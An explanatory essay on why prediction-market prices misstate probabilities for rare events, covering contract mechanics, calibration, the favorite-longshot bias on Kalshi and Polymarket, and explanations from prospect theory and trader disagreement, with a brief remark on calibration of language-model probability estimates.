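# Why market prices misstate probabilities near 0 and 1, and how to get calibrated rare-event estimates from language models

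## How a contract price is read as a probability

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts about future events. The standard product, an event contract, pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Every event has a Yes and a No contract, and only one of them pays. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange, have offered contracts on American elections since 1988. Kalshi, which received a federal license in 2020, lists contracts on inflation figures, the weather, the Oscars and (since 2025) sports. Trading on the exchanges overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the agency's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

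Most people who look at these markets never trade on them and just read the price as a probability. The platforms encourage this. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?*, for example, equates a 70% chance of a product launch with a Yes price of 70 cents. Reading prices this way does little harm in the middle of the range. It is riskier near 0 and 1, because the true chance behind a 3-cent price might be 3% or 1%, and anyone who relies on that price to buy insurance or plan for a disaster could be wrong by a factor of three.

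### One trade, from purchase to payout

On September 1, two traders take opposite sides of a contract on whether a country's prime minister will leave office by December 31. One buys Yes at 3 cents and the other buys No at 97 cents, and the platform holds the combined $1. If the prime minister leaves by the deadline, the Yes buyer receives the dollar, a gain of 97 cents on a 3-cent stake. Otherwise, the No buyer receives it, a gain of 3 cents on a 97-cent stake. Neither trader can lose more than their stake.

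Collateral is the money that a trader must leave with the platform in the meantime. Some platforms treat the second trader as a seller of Yes instead of a buyer of No, which changes the bookkeeping but ties up the same amount of money. Under the rules in Polymarket's *Collateral and Margin*, someone who sells a 3-cent Yes receives the 3 cents and posts a full dollar, leaving them with 97 cents less to spend. Stock and futures traders can often put down a fraction of what they might lose. For event contracts, Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* explains that the CFTC requires retail traders who clear their own trades to fund the whole position in advance. This removes any risk that the loser fails to pay.

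Related contracts are a partial exception. Suppose five people are candidates for one job and a trader buys No on two of them at 97 cents each. At most one of the two can get the job, so at least one No must pay $1. A trader who opts in to the scheme described in Kalshi's *Collateral Return* gets that dollar back immediately, so only 94 of the 194 cents stay locked. The scheme doesn't apply to a No contract that stands alone, like the one on the prime minister.

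The money comes back at settlement, when the platform rules on what happened and pays the winning side. The contract's terms name the source that determines the outcome, such as a government agency or a sports league. According to Kalshi's *Market FAQs*, the ruling often follows within about three hours of the outcome, but it can take longer if the source is slow. Robinhood's *What are event contracts?* gives the example of a US presidential election, which is held in November and typically certified only in January. In the prime minister's case, a resignation in October can pay the Yes buyer that month, while the No buyer, who will probably win, has to wait all four months to collect 3 cents. Either of them can leave early by selling the position at the current market price.

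### The order book, and which price to read

Traders on these exchanges deal with one another, not with the house. A maker posts an offer with a side, a price and a quantity. A taker accepts one of the posted offers. The order book is the list of offers still open.

Because Yes and No together always pay $1, a bid for one is also an offer to sell the other. A bid of 97 cents for No, for example, is also an offer to sell Yes at 3 cents. Kalshi's *Orderbook Responses* lists only bids for this reason. In the trade above, a maker might have bid 97 cents for No, and a taker who wanted Yes might have accepted. Suppose the best bid for Yes was 2 cents. Then anyone who wanted No immediately had to pay 98 cents. The bid–ask spread is the gap between the 2 cents that buyers of Yes bid and the 3 cents that sellers of Yes ask. That one-cent spread is a third of the price of this contract, but it would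 be only 2% of the price of a 50-cent contract.

So "the price" can mean several numbers. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) shows a Kalshi market from May 7, 2025, on whether US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. A taker could buy Yes for 32 cents or No for 72 cents, a total of $1.04. The last trade in Yes had been at 28 cents, which the website displayed as 28%. A reader could just as well have said 32%, or taken the midpoint and said 30%. That difference would hardly change a reader's view of inflation, but using 3% instead of 2% for the prime minister's exit raises the estimate by half.

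### The argument that price equals probability

The case for reading the price as a probability rests on what a certain kind of trader would do. Call the price of Yes *p* and the trader's own estimate of the chance *q*. Buying Yes brings a gain of 1 − *p* with probability *q* and a loss of *p* with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected profit is

*q*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* − *p*.

Buying No at 1 − *p* has an expected profit of *p* − *q*. A risk-neutral trader, who cares only about the average gain and not about how much the results vary, therefore buys Yes when *p* is below *q* and No when *p* is above *q*.

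Now suppose everyone knows there is a 2% chance that the prime minister will leave. If Yes trades at 3 cents, No costs 97 cents but is worth 98 cents on average, so traders buy No until its price rises to 98 cents and Yes falls to 2. If the true chance were 4%, they would buy Yes until it rose to 4 cents. Traders expect to gain at any price that differs from the true chance, so the price moves until the two match.

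This argument assumes that everyone already knows the true probability, which the market is supposed to reveal. When traders disagree, the price depends on both their beliefs and how much each of them stakes. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, show that the price equals the average belief if traders have logarithmic utility (a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to rich and poor), wealth is unrelated to belief, and nobody has an outside stake in the event that the contract would insure. Risk-neutral traders do not meet the first condition. In Manski (2004), *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, each of these traders puts a fixed budget entirely on one side. At a price of *p*, their average belief can then lie anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*².

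Manski remarks that this interval is narrow near 0 and 1, so extreme prices are quite informative about the average belief. That is true in percentage points, since the interval at 3 cents runs from 0.09% to 5.9%, a width of less than 6 points, compared with 50 points at 50 cents. But the two ends are about one chance in 1,100 and one chance in 17, which a planner would treat very differently. Even a price that exactly matched the average belief would be only as accurate as that belief.

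The full list of what the argument takes for granted is longer:

- Traders' beliefs are right on average, and the price weighs them in the right way.
- Traders want nothing from the contract except money. They do not pay extra for excitement or for protection against a loss elsewhere.
- Trading is free. There are no fees and no spread, and the price can settle at any value, including 2.4 cents.
- Locked-up money costs nothing, so that a dollar in December is as good as a dollar in September.
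- The platform always rules correctly, and traders are sure that it will.
- Traders who spot a wrong price have enough money to move it.

Each of these fails to some degree in real markets. The failures matter so much near 0 and 1 because traders earn little by correcting a price there. A trader who knows that the true chance is 2% and buys No at 97 cents expects to make one cent, or about 1%. That cent has to cover the fee, four months without the use of the money, and the risk of a wrong ruling. If it doesn't, the trader won't buy, and Yes stays at 3 cents.

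### Calibration

We can check whether prices work as probabilities despite all this, but only across many forecasts. If the prime minister resigns, that does not prove the 3% price wrong, since events with a 3% chance do happen. Forecasts are calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 5% of all the events given a 5% chance happen.

A calibration curve is the usual way to check how well prices match outcomes. It groups contracts by price and plots the share of each group that won against the price. Perfect calibration gives a straight line at 45 degrees. Bürgi and colleagues drew such a curve for Kalshi from 313,972 prices of contracts that traded between 2021 and April 2025, counting the Yes and the No side of every trade. About two-thirds of those prices lay at the two ends of the curve, at 10 cents or below or at 90 cents or above.

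Calibration error turns the picture into one number. If group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* forecasts, with an average stated probability *p*ₖ and an observed frequency *o*ₖ, then

calibration error = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ |*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ|.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 contracts priced at 5 cents win, and 980 of 1,000 contracts priced at 95 cents win. The win rates differ from the prices by 2 and 3 percentage points, so the calibration error, which is the average gap, is 2.5 points.

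Small samples make calibration hard to judge for rare events. If 100 independent contracts each have a true 5% chance of winning, luck alone typically moves the number of winners up or down by about two, so seeing only 3 winners is little evidence that the true chance is below 5%. With 2,000 contracts, the typical error in the observed rate shrinks to half a percentage point, and a true rate of 3% would be clearly distinguishable from 5%.

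A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, gives the example of sports without draws. Because every match has one winner and one loser, a forecaster who gives every team a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone predict who will win. A forecaster who calls each team certain to win or certain to lose, and is wrong 1% of the time, has a calibration error of one percentage point but makes far better forecasts.

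The same thing happens with rare events, where it is easier to miss. Suppose 30 of 1,000 possible crises occur. A forecaster who gives each one a 3% chance is calibrated. A forecaster who gives fifty of them a 60% chance and the rest 0% is also calibrated if all thirty fall among the fifty, but only this second forecaster warns us which crises are more likely. Decker concludes that calibration is "kind of a dumb standard" and prefers the Brier score, a scoring rule that also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. This is a fair complaint about ranking forecasters by calibration alone. But whether a 3-cent price means a 3% chance is a question about calibration, and a forecast that separates likely events from unlikely ones can still be miscalibrated.

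### The favorite-longshot bias

One calibration failure that researchers have repeatedly found in betting, including at racetracks long before anyone traded contracts online, is the favorite-longshot bias. Longshots win less often than their prices imply, and favorites win more often. A longshot is a contract with a low price, usually under 10 cents, and a favorite is one with a high price, usually 90 cents or more. On a calibration curve, the points fall below the 45-degree line at low prices and above it at high prices. Bürgi and colleagues found this pattern on Kalshi.

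A departure this slight on the curve may still matter to the buyer, because the return depends on the ratio of the win rate to the price, not the difference between them. If contracts at price *p* win a share *w* of the time, the average return before fees is *w*/*p* − 1. The 5-cent and 95-cent rows below are Bürgi and colleagues' illustration; the others apply the same formula.

| Contract price | Share that win | Gap in percentage points | Average return before fees |
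|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 2% | −1 | −33% |
| 5 cents | 3% | −2 | −40% |
| 50 cents | 48% | −2 | −4% |
| 95 cents | 98% | +3 | +3.2% |
| 97 cents | 98% | +1 | +1.0% |

If a contract is priced two points above the true probability, the buyer loses 4% on average at 50 cents and 40% at 5 cents. Near $1, a contract priced three points too low earns the buyer only about 3% on average.

The percentage returns are lopsided because the two sides stake different amounts. If 5-cent Yes contracts win 3% of the time, the No contracts on the other side cost 95 cents and win 97% of the time. Over 100 such trades, the Yes buyers pay $5 and get back $3, while the No buyers pay $95 and get back $97. The $2 that the Yes buyers lose to the No buyers is 40% of the Yes stake and 2.1% of the No stake. An average return taken over contracts can therefore be strongly negative even though, before fees, traders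 only pass money to each other. In this example, the plain average of −40% and +2.1% is about −19%.

A reader of prices faces a similar asymmetry. Taking the 5-cent price at face value overstates a 3% chance by two-thirds. Taking the 95-cent price at face value puts the favorite's chance of failing at 5% when it is really 2%, a larger relative error that is easy to miss because 95% is close to 98%.

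A language model asked for the chance of a rare event also gives a number close to 0, and checking whether the events it puts at 3% happen 3% of the time requires comparing its estimates with many outcomes. Training shapes the model's estimate much as trading shapes a price. If training rewards anything besides an accurate probability, the estimate can be off by a few percentage points, which is a large error for a probability near 0.

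## How large the distortion is

For decades, the evidence for the favorite-longshot bias came mainly from racetracks. Griffith described it among American horse-race bettors in 1949. Ali (1977) studied more than 20,000 races and, according to *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026), found that bettors exaggerated low chances of winning and understated high ones. Thaler and Ziemba reviewed the evidence on racetracks and lotteries in 1988. But racetrack betting works differently from trading on an exchange. The track takes a cut of the money and divides the rest among the winners, and a bettor who thinks a longshot is overrated can only back the other horses.

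On an exchange, that bettor could buy No, so we might expect the bias to shrink or vanish. Early evidence was consistent with this. According to Bürgi and colleagues, Berg and Rietz (2019) found no favorite-longshot bias in the prices of the Iowa Electronic Markets, which charged no fees and limited stakes. On Intrade, a larger exchange that has since shut down, Page and Clemen (2013) found the bias only in contracts far from closing. Kalshi and Polymarket now provide far more data, which show the bias again, though its size depends heavily on how one counts.

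### Kalshi: cheap contracts lose most of their buyers' money

Bürgi and colleagues drew their Kalshi prices from 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events. They kept contracts that had been open for at least a day, had at least $1,000 in trading and had a final spread of no more than 20 cents. For each contract, they took the last price before closing and the last price, if any, in each of the ten preceding 24-hour intervals. Long-lived contracts therefore count many times. The 6,754 contracts with prices on all eleven days make up 15% of the contracts but 47% of the prices.

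Buyers who paid 10 cents or less for a contract lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. Losses shrank as the price rose, and contracts above 50 cents earned small positive returns. The average return, with every contract counted equally, was about −20% before fees.

A fitted line gives a better idea of what this means for a reader of prices. Across all Yes contracts, the average profit before fees, in cents, was roughly

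profit = −1.74 + 0.034 × price.

At 5 cents this comes to a loss of 1.6 cents, so a 5-cent Yes won about 3.4% of the time. At 95 cents it comes to a gain of 1.5 cents, so a 95-cent Yes won 96.5% of the time. At 3 cents the line implies a win rate of about 1.4%, less than half the price. The line can't be right at the lowest prices, since it implies a negative win rate at 1 cent, but it shows why the average loss below 10 cents is so large. The shortfall stays near 1.5 cents as the price falls, so it becomes a larger share of the price.

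The bias persisted even in the most heavily traded contracts. Bürgi and colleagues split the contracts into five equal groups by volume and fitted the line to the closing prices in each. A 5-cent Yes was overpriced by about 2.2 cents in the least traded group and by 1.5 cents in the most traded group. The bias was at least as strong in contracts with the largest average trade as in the others.

They also report some evidence that the bias weakened in 2025, when the slope of the line fell to 0.021 from 0.048 the year before. But the slope had been almost as low in 2022, and the 2025 data stop in April. The constant also hardly changed, so on the 2025 line a 5-cent Yes is still overpriced by about 1.7 cents, slightly more than in 2024. The underpricing of expensive Yes contracts nearly disappeared, falling from 2.8 cents to 0.1 cents at a price of 95 cents.

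### Polymarket: three ways to count the same purchases

In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) used a much larger dataset of 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. They excluded buyers who traded mostly with a handful of partners, a sign of sham trading, and kept only purchases in contracts that had settled by the end of the period. That left 561 million purchases worth $22.5 billion. They valued each purchase as if the buyer had held it until settlement, without deducting fees.

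Polymarket lists related contracts under a common heading. For example, the heading for the 2024 presidential election had separate contracts on Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and other candidates. In this section, an event group means all the contracts under one heading. Half of the groups contain a single contract, but the largest contains 144. The researchers could average over contracts, dollars or event groups, and for longshots even the sign of the result depends on which they choose.

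| How purchases count | Longshot return (below 10 cents) | Longshot win rate minus price | Favorite return (90 cents or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every contract equally | −6.30% | +0.24 points | +0.28% |
| Every dollar equally | −19.35% | −0.23 points | +0.83% |
| Every event group equally | +4.09% | +0.20 points | +0.39% |

The longshot return by dollars is the least certain of the three. Its 95% interval runs from −47% to +8%, so the data are compatible with no loss. Buyers put much of their longshot money into relatively few event groups, and a winning longshot pays more than ten times its price, so a few different outcomes could have changed the total a lot. The intervals by contract (−8.4% to −4.2%) and by event group (+1.3% to +6.9%) both exclude zero, but they have opposite signs.

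For example, suppose an exchange lists 100 event groups with one longshot each. It also lists ten press conferences where traders bet on which words the speaker will use, with 20 unlikely words each. Every contract costs 5 cents. Six of the 100 single longshots win, and so do 6 of the 200 words.

- The single longshots cost $5 and pay $6, a return of +20%. The words cost $10 and pay $6, a return of −40%.
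- Counted by contract, the buyer of one of each spends $15 and gets back $12, a return of −20%.
- Counted by event group, 100 groups average +20% and ten groups average −40%, which makes +14.5% overall.
- If traders buy 100 of every word but only one of every single longshot, they spend $1,005 and get back $606, a return of about −40%.

The prices and outcomes are the same in each of these lines. The press conferences make up 9% of the groups, 67% of the contracts and more than 99% of the money.

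Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe find the same two effects in the real data. When they gave every event group equal weight instead of every contract, the longshot return rose by 10.3 percentage points, so groups with many contracts tended to have lower longshot returns, though returns did not fall steadily with the number of contracts. When they then weighted the groups by longshot spending, the return fell by 23.4 points, so groups with more longshot spending also tended to have lower returns. How they weighted contracts within a group hardly mattered.

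The right count depends on the question. The return by dollars measures what longshot buyers as a whole lost, about $53 million on $274 million. The count by contract is better for interpreting the price of a contract picked at random. The count by group accounts for the fact that contracts in one group often win or lose together, so contracts on 20 words from one speech amount to much less than 20 independent tests of the market. But Polymarket's headings are a rough guide to independence, since some hold alternative answers to one question and others hold loosely related questions. For that reason, the researchers treat the count by group as secondary.

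Counted by contract, longshots on Polymarket lost 6.3% of their buyers' money, even though the win-rate column shows that they won slightly more often than their prices implied. Suppose one set of contracts costs 1 cent and wins 0.5% of the time, and an equally large set costs 8 cents and wins 9.2% of the time. The win rates differ from the prices by −0.5 and +1.2 percentage points, an average of +0.35. The returns are −50% and +15%, an average of −17.5%. A small shortfall among the cheapest contracts can outweigh a larger surplus among the others because returns are divided by price. Longshots can therefore lose money even when their prices are not too high on average.

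The pattern also appears at prices above 10 cents. On Polymarket, counting by contract, most contracts priced below 50 cents lost money and most priced above 50 cents made money. The heaviest losses came at about 20 to 25 cents on Polymarket and at the lowest prices on Kalshi.

### Makers and takers

Makers name their own price and wait for someone to accept it, so they should get better deals than takers. Bürgi and colleagues measured the difference directly, because Kalshi's records identify the maker and the taker in every trade. Takers lost 31.46% on the average contract and makers lost 9.64%. The takers' loss includes the fee, which makers did not pay during those years.

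Part of the gap between makers and takers comes from what each side bought. Makers bought 43.5% of the contracts priced at 10 cents or less and 56.5% of those at 90 cents or more. They earned 2.6% on average on contracts they bought at 50 cents or more. But makers, like takers, lost money on cheap contracts, so paying the seller's asking price cannot be the whole cause of the bias. On the last day before closing, their losses on cheap contracts were about as bad as takers'.

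Longshot buyers also lost money on Polymarket, and the size of the loss again depends on how it is counted. Counted by contract, they lost 31.2% when they accepted a seller's offer and 3.5% when they posted their own. Counted by dollars, they lost 22.2% and 17.6%. The 31.2% covers only longshots, while the similar Kalshi figure covers every price, so the match is a coincidence. Buyers who accepted offers on favorites also lost 0.46% by contract, so accepting offers could lose money at both ends of the price range.

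Makers can also lose money when bad news arrives and someone sells to them before they can withdraw an outdated offer. If that caused the longshot losses, prices should drop soon after a maker buys. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tracked one set of makers' longshot purchases and found that their market value was 4.9% above cost after five minutes and 6.6% above cost after a day. By settlement, the purchases had lost 36%. They caution that some purchases may still have been made at outdated prices, but most of the loss came later than outdated offers would suggest, after other traders had been paying even more for the same contracts.

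As on Kalshi, heavy trading did not protect longshot buyers. The researchers ranked longshot purchases by how much money had already changed hands in the contract. Purchases in the most heavily traded quarter lost 28.7%, while those in the other three quarters lost between 4% and 7%. Heavily traded contracts may also differ from the rest in other ways. Decker tried to get around this by using the winnings that Polymarket traders carry from one market to another, which bring extra money into a market partly by luck. He found that this money changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run.

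### The bias by subject

Sports is the main exception on Polymarket. The table gives returns by category, first with every contract counted equally and then with every dollar counted equally.

| Category | Longshots, by contract | Longshots, by dollar | Favorites, by contract | Favorites, by dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% | +1.04% | +1.42% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% | +0.64% | +0.54% |
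| Culture | −26.5% | −18.8% | +0.74% | +0.83% |
| Tech | −20.7% | −18.9% | +0.82% | +0.85% |
| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% | +0.09% | +1.83% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% | +0.50% | +0.03% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% | −0.23% | +0.14% |

Only politics and crypto show longshot losses and favorite gains that are statistically clear under both counts. The finance losses come from a few contracts that attracted a lot of money, and weather longshots lose under one count but gain under the other. In sports, neither longshot figure is distinguishable from zero, and the interval for the figure by dollars, −75% to +111%, is so wide that it provides almost no evidence.

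The average return of −6.3% across all contracts combines a small gain in sports, which supplies just over half of the contracts with longshot purchases, with an average loss of about 16% everywhere else. The 16% loss is therefore more relevant to a 4-cent price on a resignation or a product launch.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, looked at both exchanges and added the time left until closing. The data cover 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts up to the end of 2025. Le fitted a curve to each subject and horizon that relates the odds implied by the price to the true odds:

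true odds = *c* × (price odds)^*b*.

The odds of an event with probability *q* are *q*/(1 − *q*), so a 10-cent price means odds of 1 to 9. The constant *c* raises or lowers the odds of Yes at every price. The exponent *b*, which Le calls the slope, measures whether prices lie too close to 50 cents or too far from it. If *b* is 1 and *c* is 1, prices are calibrated. A slope above 1 is the favorite-longshot bias, and a slope below 1 is its reverse. With *c* at 1, a slope of 1.83 turns odds of 1 to 9 into about 1 to 56. Applied to a few of Le's estimates for Kalshi, the same arithmetic gives very different meanings for one price:

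| Subject and time to closing | Slope | Chance behind a 10-cent price, if *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, one week to one month | 1.83 | 1.8% |
| Politics, under one hour | 1.34 | 5.0% |
| Sports, over one month | 1.74 | 2.1% |
| Sports, two days to one week | 1.04 | 9.2% |
| Weather, over one month | 1.37 | 4.7% |
| Weather, under one hour | 0.69 | 18.0% |

These conversions are rough. Le left out prices below 5 and above 95 cents because a one-cent step changes the odds too much there, so the curves don't directly cover a 2-cent contract. Related contracts also make the slopes much less certain than the number of trades suggests, and Le attributes roughly half of the variation among the slopes to noise. Politics still stands out, with a calibration error on Kalshi of 11.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 or less in every other category, and an average slope on Polymarket of 1.45.

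Bürgi and colleagues' earlier results for Kalshi's political contracts differ from Le's. The slope of their profit line was too small to distinguish from zero, though the F-test still rejected accurate pricing and cheap Yes contracts were overpriced by almost 2 cents. Bürgi and colleagues gave every daily price the same weight and went back no more than ten days, while Le covered every horizon and weighted trades by size. Trade size had a large effect in Kalshi's political markets, where the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, but the effect was not robust on Polymarket.

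For crypto, Le's average slope of 1.06 on Polymarket and the double-digit losses on longshots that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe report could describe the same prices. They seem to disagree only because they measure the distortion on different scales. Even a slope this close to the ideal value of 1 turns an 8-cent price into a 7.0% chance, and a buyer who pays that price loses 13% on average.

### Weather, where favorites become too expensive

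In weather contracts, the bias reverses within two days. Qiu and Qiu studied Polymarket's contracts on the daily high temperature in ten cities. Each contract covers one narrow temperature range, and exactly one range wins. Their data contain 2,189 city-days and 8.5 million trades from December 2025 to July 2026. They measured prices at fixed times before the daily temperature peak.

Longshots were slightly overpriced 30 to 48 hours ahead, by about 0.9 percentage points at 48 hours, and slightly underpriced in the last 3 to 9 hours. Favorites, which the study defines as contracts between 75 and 95 cents, were badly overpriced in the last 12 hours. They won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices six hours before the peak implied. With that error, an 85-cent contract has about a 75% chance of winning, so its chance of losing is about 25% rather than the 15% its price implies.

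Qiu and Qiu measured these errors over the months up to May, then used July to test whether buying No would have been profitable. Buying No against late favorites returned 55% before fees, but on only 184 trades, and the interval after fees runs from about 2% to 103%. Early longshots had been mildly overpriced, but buying No against them in July lost 0.13% before fees, because each No cost almost a dollar and won only 97.8% of the time.

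Le's slopes are below 1 for Kalshi weather contracts in their final two days, which fits this account. Polymarket returns do not show the same overpricing for favorites at 90 cents or more, which suggests that it occurs mostly among favorites priced in the 70s and 80s. A rule that always moves extreme prices further toward 0 and 1 would make the prices of late weather favorites less accurate.

### A million forecasts that look well calibrated

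In October 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer, Ben-Sachar and Gilead published a much more favorable assessment in *PNAS*. It covers about a million settled questions from Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold (where people trade play money) and Metaculus (where forecasters compete without trading). Events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, reports that this held across platforms and subjects and that calibration emerged early, while uncertainty was still high. Tabarrok (2026) praised the result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

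The result from the million forecasts is compatible with the findings above, because errors of a point or two near 0 are hard to see on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%. On Polymarket, the average gap between price and win rate among longshots was a quarter of a percentage point, small enough to count as good calibration, yet longshot buyers lost money whether returns are weighted by contract or by dollar. The million forecasts also include two platforms where no one bets real money, so they don't isolate the prices of event contracts.

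According to Blizovsky's (2026) Hebrew article on the Tel Aviv University study, the study's finer analysis found that forecasts were systematically too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. This error differs from the favorite-longshot bias, which affects Yes and No alike. If traders overrate the chance of war in general, a Yes on an invasion is too expensive at both 5 cents and 95 cents. In Le's formula, this error affects the constant and not the slope. The two errors add up for anyone using a market to judge the risk of a rare disaster, because the contract of interest is usually a cheap Yes.

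### Direction and size across the two exchanges

Favorites are underpriced more consistently than longshots are overpriced. Contracts at 90 cents or more returned slightly more than they cost on Kalshi and under all three ways of counting on Polymarket. The exceptions are also narrower: sports favorites and takers' purchases on Polymarket, each counted by contract, and weather contracts priced in the 70s and 80s shortly before the temperature peak. The gains stayed below 1% for Polymarket as a whole and below 2% in every category.

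Measured by contract, longshots lose money on both exchanges, but the 60% loss on Kalshi and the 6% loss on Polymarket are not directly comparable. The Kalshi figure includes takers' fees and samples each contract's price once a day, so a contract that stays at 1 cent for ten days is counted ten times. The Polymarket figure counts each contract once and comes from a dataset that is half sports. Kalshi opened its sports markets only in January 2025, and Bürgi and colleagues get similar results when they exclude the category that includes sports.

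Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe averaged returns by event, but Bürgi and colleagues did not, so Kalshi's longshot losses might shrink or disappear under that method. Kalshi's events had 3.7 traded Yes contracts on average. Bürgi and colleagues adjusted their error margins for links among contracts in the same event, which makes the bias hard to attribute to chance but doesn't change how much each event counts toward the average return.

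No single correction therefore works for every 3-cent price. On Kalshi, the fitted line gives a true chance of about 1.4%. On Polymarket, correcting for the average error below 10 cents would give between 2.8% and 3.2%, and whether the correction raises or lowers the estimate depends on the counting method. That average also hides larger relative errors among the cheapest contracts. It combines political longshots, which lost 16% by contract and 46% by dollar, with sports longshots, which showed no clear loss.

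## Traders' beliefs, tastes and disagreements

Makers on Kalshi lost money on cheap contracts even though they named their own prices and paid no fees. So at least part of the favorite-longshot bias probably comes from what traders believe or want. They may overestimate a 1% chance, or they may know that it is 1% and pay extra for the hope of a big win. Or they may be right on average but disagree so much that the price differs from the true probability. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias* (2008) that researchers have found it hard to tell these explanations apart because all three predict the same bias.

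### Misjudged chances or a taste for risk

According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between gambles, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A formula by Prelec turns a true probability *p* into the weight that people give it:

*w*(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)^*a*).

If *a* is 1, the weight equals the probability. A lower *a* pulls the weights away from 0 and 1. In *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) fit this formula to American horse races with an *a* of 0.928. At that value, a 1% chance counts as 1.6% and a 98% chance as 97.4%. Someone who paid 1.6 cents for a 1% chance of $1 would lose 38% on average.

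In 1965 Weitzman set out the rival explanation, that bettors know the true chances and like risk. A dollar on a longshot can bring in $60, while a dollar on a strong favorite earns a few cents. Someone who enjoys large, unlikely prizes will accept a worse average return for a chance at one.

The prices of simple bets can't distinguish mistaken beliefs from a taste for risk. Suppose a horse has a 1% chance of winning and pays 60/1, a profit of $60 on a $1 bet. Ignoring the track's cut, a bettor who is just willing to take this bet might believe the chance is 1 in 61, or about 1.6%. Or the bettor might know it is 1% but value ending up with $61 a hundred times as much as keeping the dollar. Any set of prices for simple bets can be fitted exactly by some set of mistaken probabilities or by some taste for risk.

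Snowberg and Wolfers got around this by looking at compound bets. Their data cover all 6.4 million horse starts in US races from 1992 to 2001, and include payouts on three kinds of compound bet for some of the races. An exacta is a bet on the first two horses in order, a quinella is on the first two in either order, and a trifecta is on the first three in order.

Bettors might judge an exacta on a 4/1 horse to win and a 9/1 horse to come second in two steps, asking whether the 4/1 horse will win and then whether the 9/1 horse will beat the rest. Each step involves a moderate chance. Bettors seem to misjudge such chances very little, because simple bets on horses in this range all lose about 18%, close to the track's cut. Their errors on the exacta would therefore stay small. If bettors like risk, however, only the final prize and its probability matter. This exacta pays about 39/1, so they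 should overpay for it as much as for a single horse at 39/1.

The actual odds for such a pair averaged 39/1 in this order and 44/1 in the reverse order, very close to the odds we would expect if bettors misjudge chances. Across all the compound bets, this explanation also predicted prices better than a taste for risk did. The errors below are percentages of the actual price.

| Bet | Number of bets | Average error, misjudged chances | Average error, taste for risk | How often misjudged chances came closer |
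|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 28.0% | 34.3% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 36.3% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 57.4% | 100% | 71.1% |

In a tougher test, Snowberg and Wolfers used exacta and quinella payouts to infer which of the top two finishers had been more likely to win. Across 60,288 races, the inferences that assumed bettors misjudge chances were positively correlated with the results, while those that assumed bettors have a taste for risk were negatively correlated.

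The errors in the table are still large, and the advantage on quinellas is slight. The result also depends on bettors pricing compound bets one step at a time. If they judge the chance of the whole combination at once, and misjudge it, they produce the same prices as bettors who like risk. The data are evidence against any theory in which only the final prize and its probability matter, including theories about the thrill of holding a long-odds ticket or the bragging rights after a win. Snowberg and Wolfers concede that the weights need not be mistakes, since someone could know that a chance is 1% and still prefer to act as if it were larger.

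Evidence from event contracts gives less support to the idea that traders misjudge chances. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe argue that if they did, the effect should be strongest near 0 and 1, but the largest gaps between price and win rate on Polymarket were in the middle. Prices were 5.9 percentage points too high at about 35 cents and 7.3 points too low at about 60 cents. Below 10 cents, the gaps never exceeded 0.53 points. The small size of those gaps proves little, since a 1-cent contract can't be overpriced by more than one point. But the gaps changed direction from one price to the next, and sports showed no clear bias. Both facts are hard to explain if people overweight small chances everywhere.

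### Disagreement without an average error

A longshot can be too expensive even if traders are right on average. This can happen when risk-neutral traders disagree and each has a fixed budget. Manski derived the condition that determines the price in such a market, as Ali had done for two-horse races in 1977.

Let *F*(*p*) be the share of traders who put the chance below *p*, and suppose that budgets are unrelated to beliefs. If Yes costs *p*, everyone with a higher estimate spends their whole budget on Yes, and everyone with a lower one spends it on No. A dollar buys 1/*p* Yes contracts or 1/(1 − *p*) No contracts. Each Yes needs a matching No, so

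(1 − *F*(*p*))/*p* = *F*(*p*)/(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to

*p* = 1 − *F*(*p*).

The price equals the share of traders who think that the chance is higher than the price.

Suppose 100 traders each have $100 to bet on the prime minister's exit. Sixty of them put the chance at 1%, 32 at 3% and 8 at 18%. The median estimate is 1% and the average is 3%, but the price is 8 cents, because at that price the eight optimists spend their $800 on 10,000 Yes contracts and the other 92 traders spend their $9,200 on 10,000 No contracts. A price of 3 cents would not last, because the optimists could afford about 26,700 Yes contracts and the others could afford at most about 9,500 No contracts. If the average estimate of 3% is right, anyone who buys Yes at 8 cents loses 62.5% of their stake on average.

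A longshot's price rises because betting against it takes a lot of money. At 8 cents, buyers of No must put up $11.50 for every dollar spent on Yes. In general, when the median estimate is below 50%, the price lies between the median and 50 cents. If the price equaled the median, half of the traders would want Yes, which is too many at so low a price. At 50 cents, fewer than half would want it, which is too few. Favorites are too cheap for the same reason, with Yes and No swapped.

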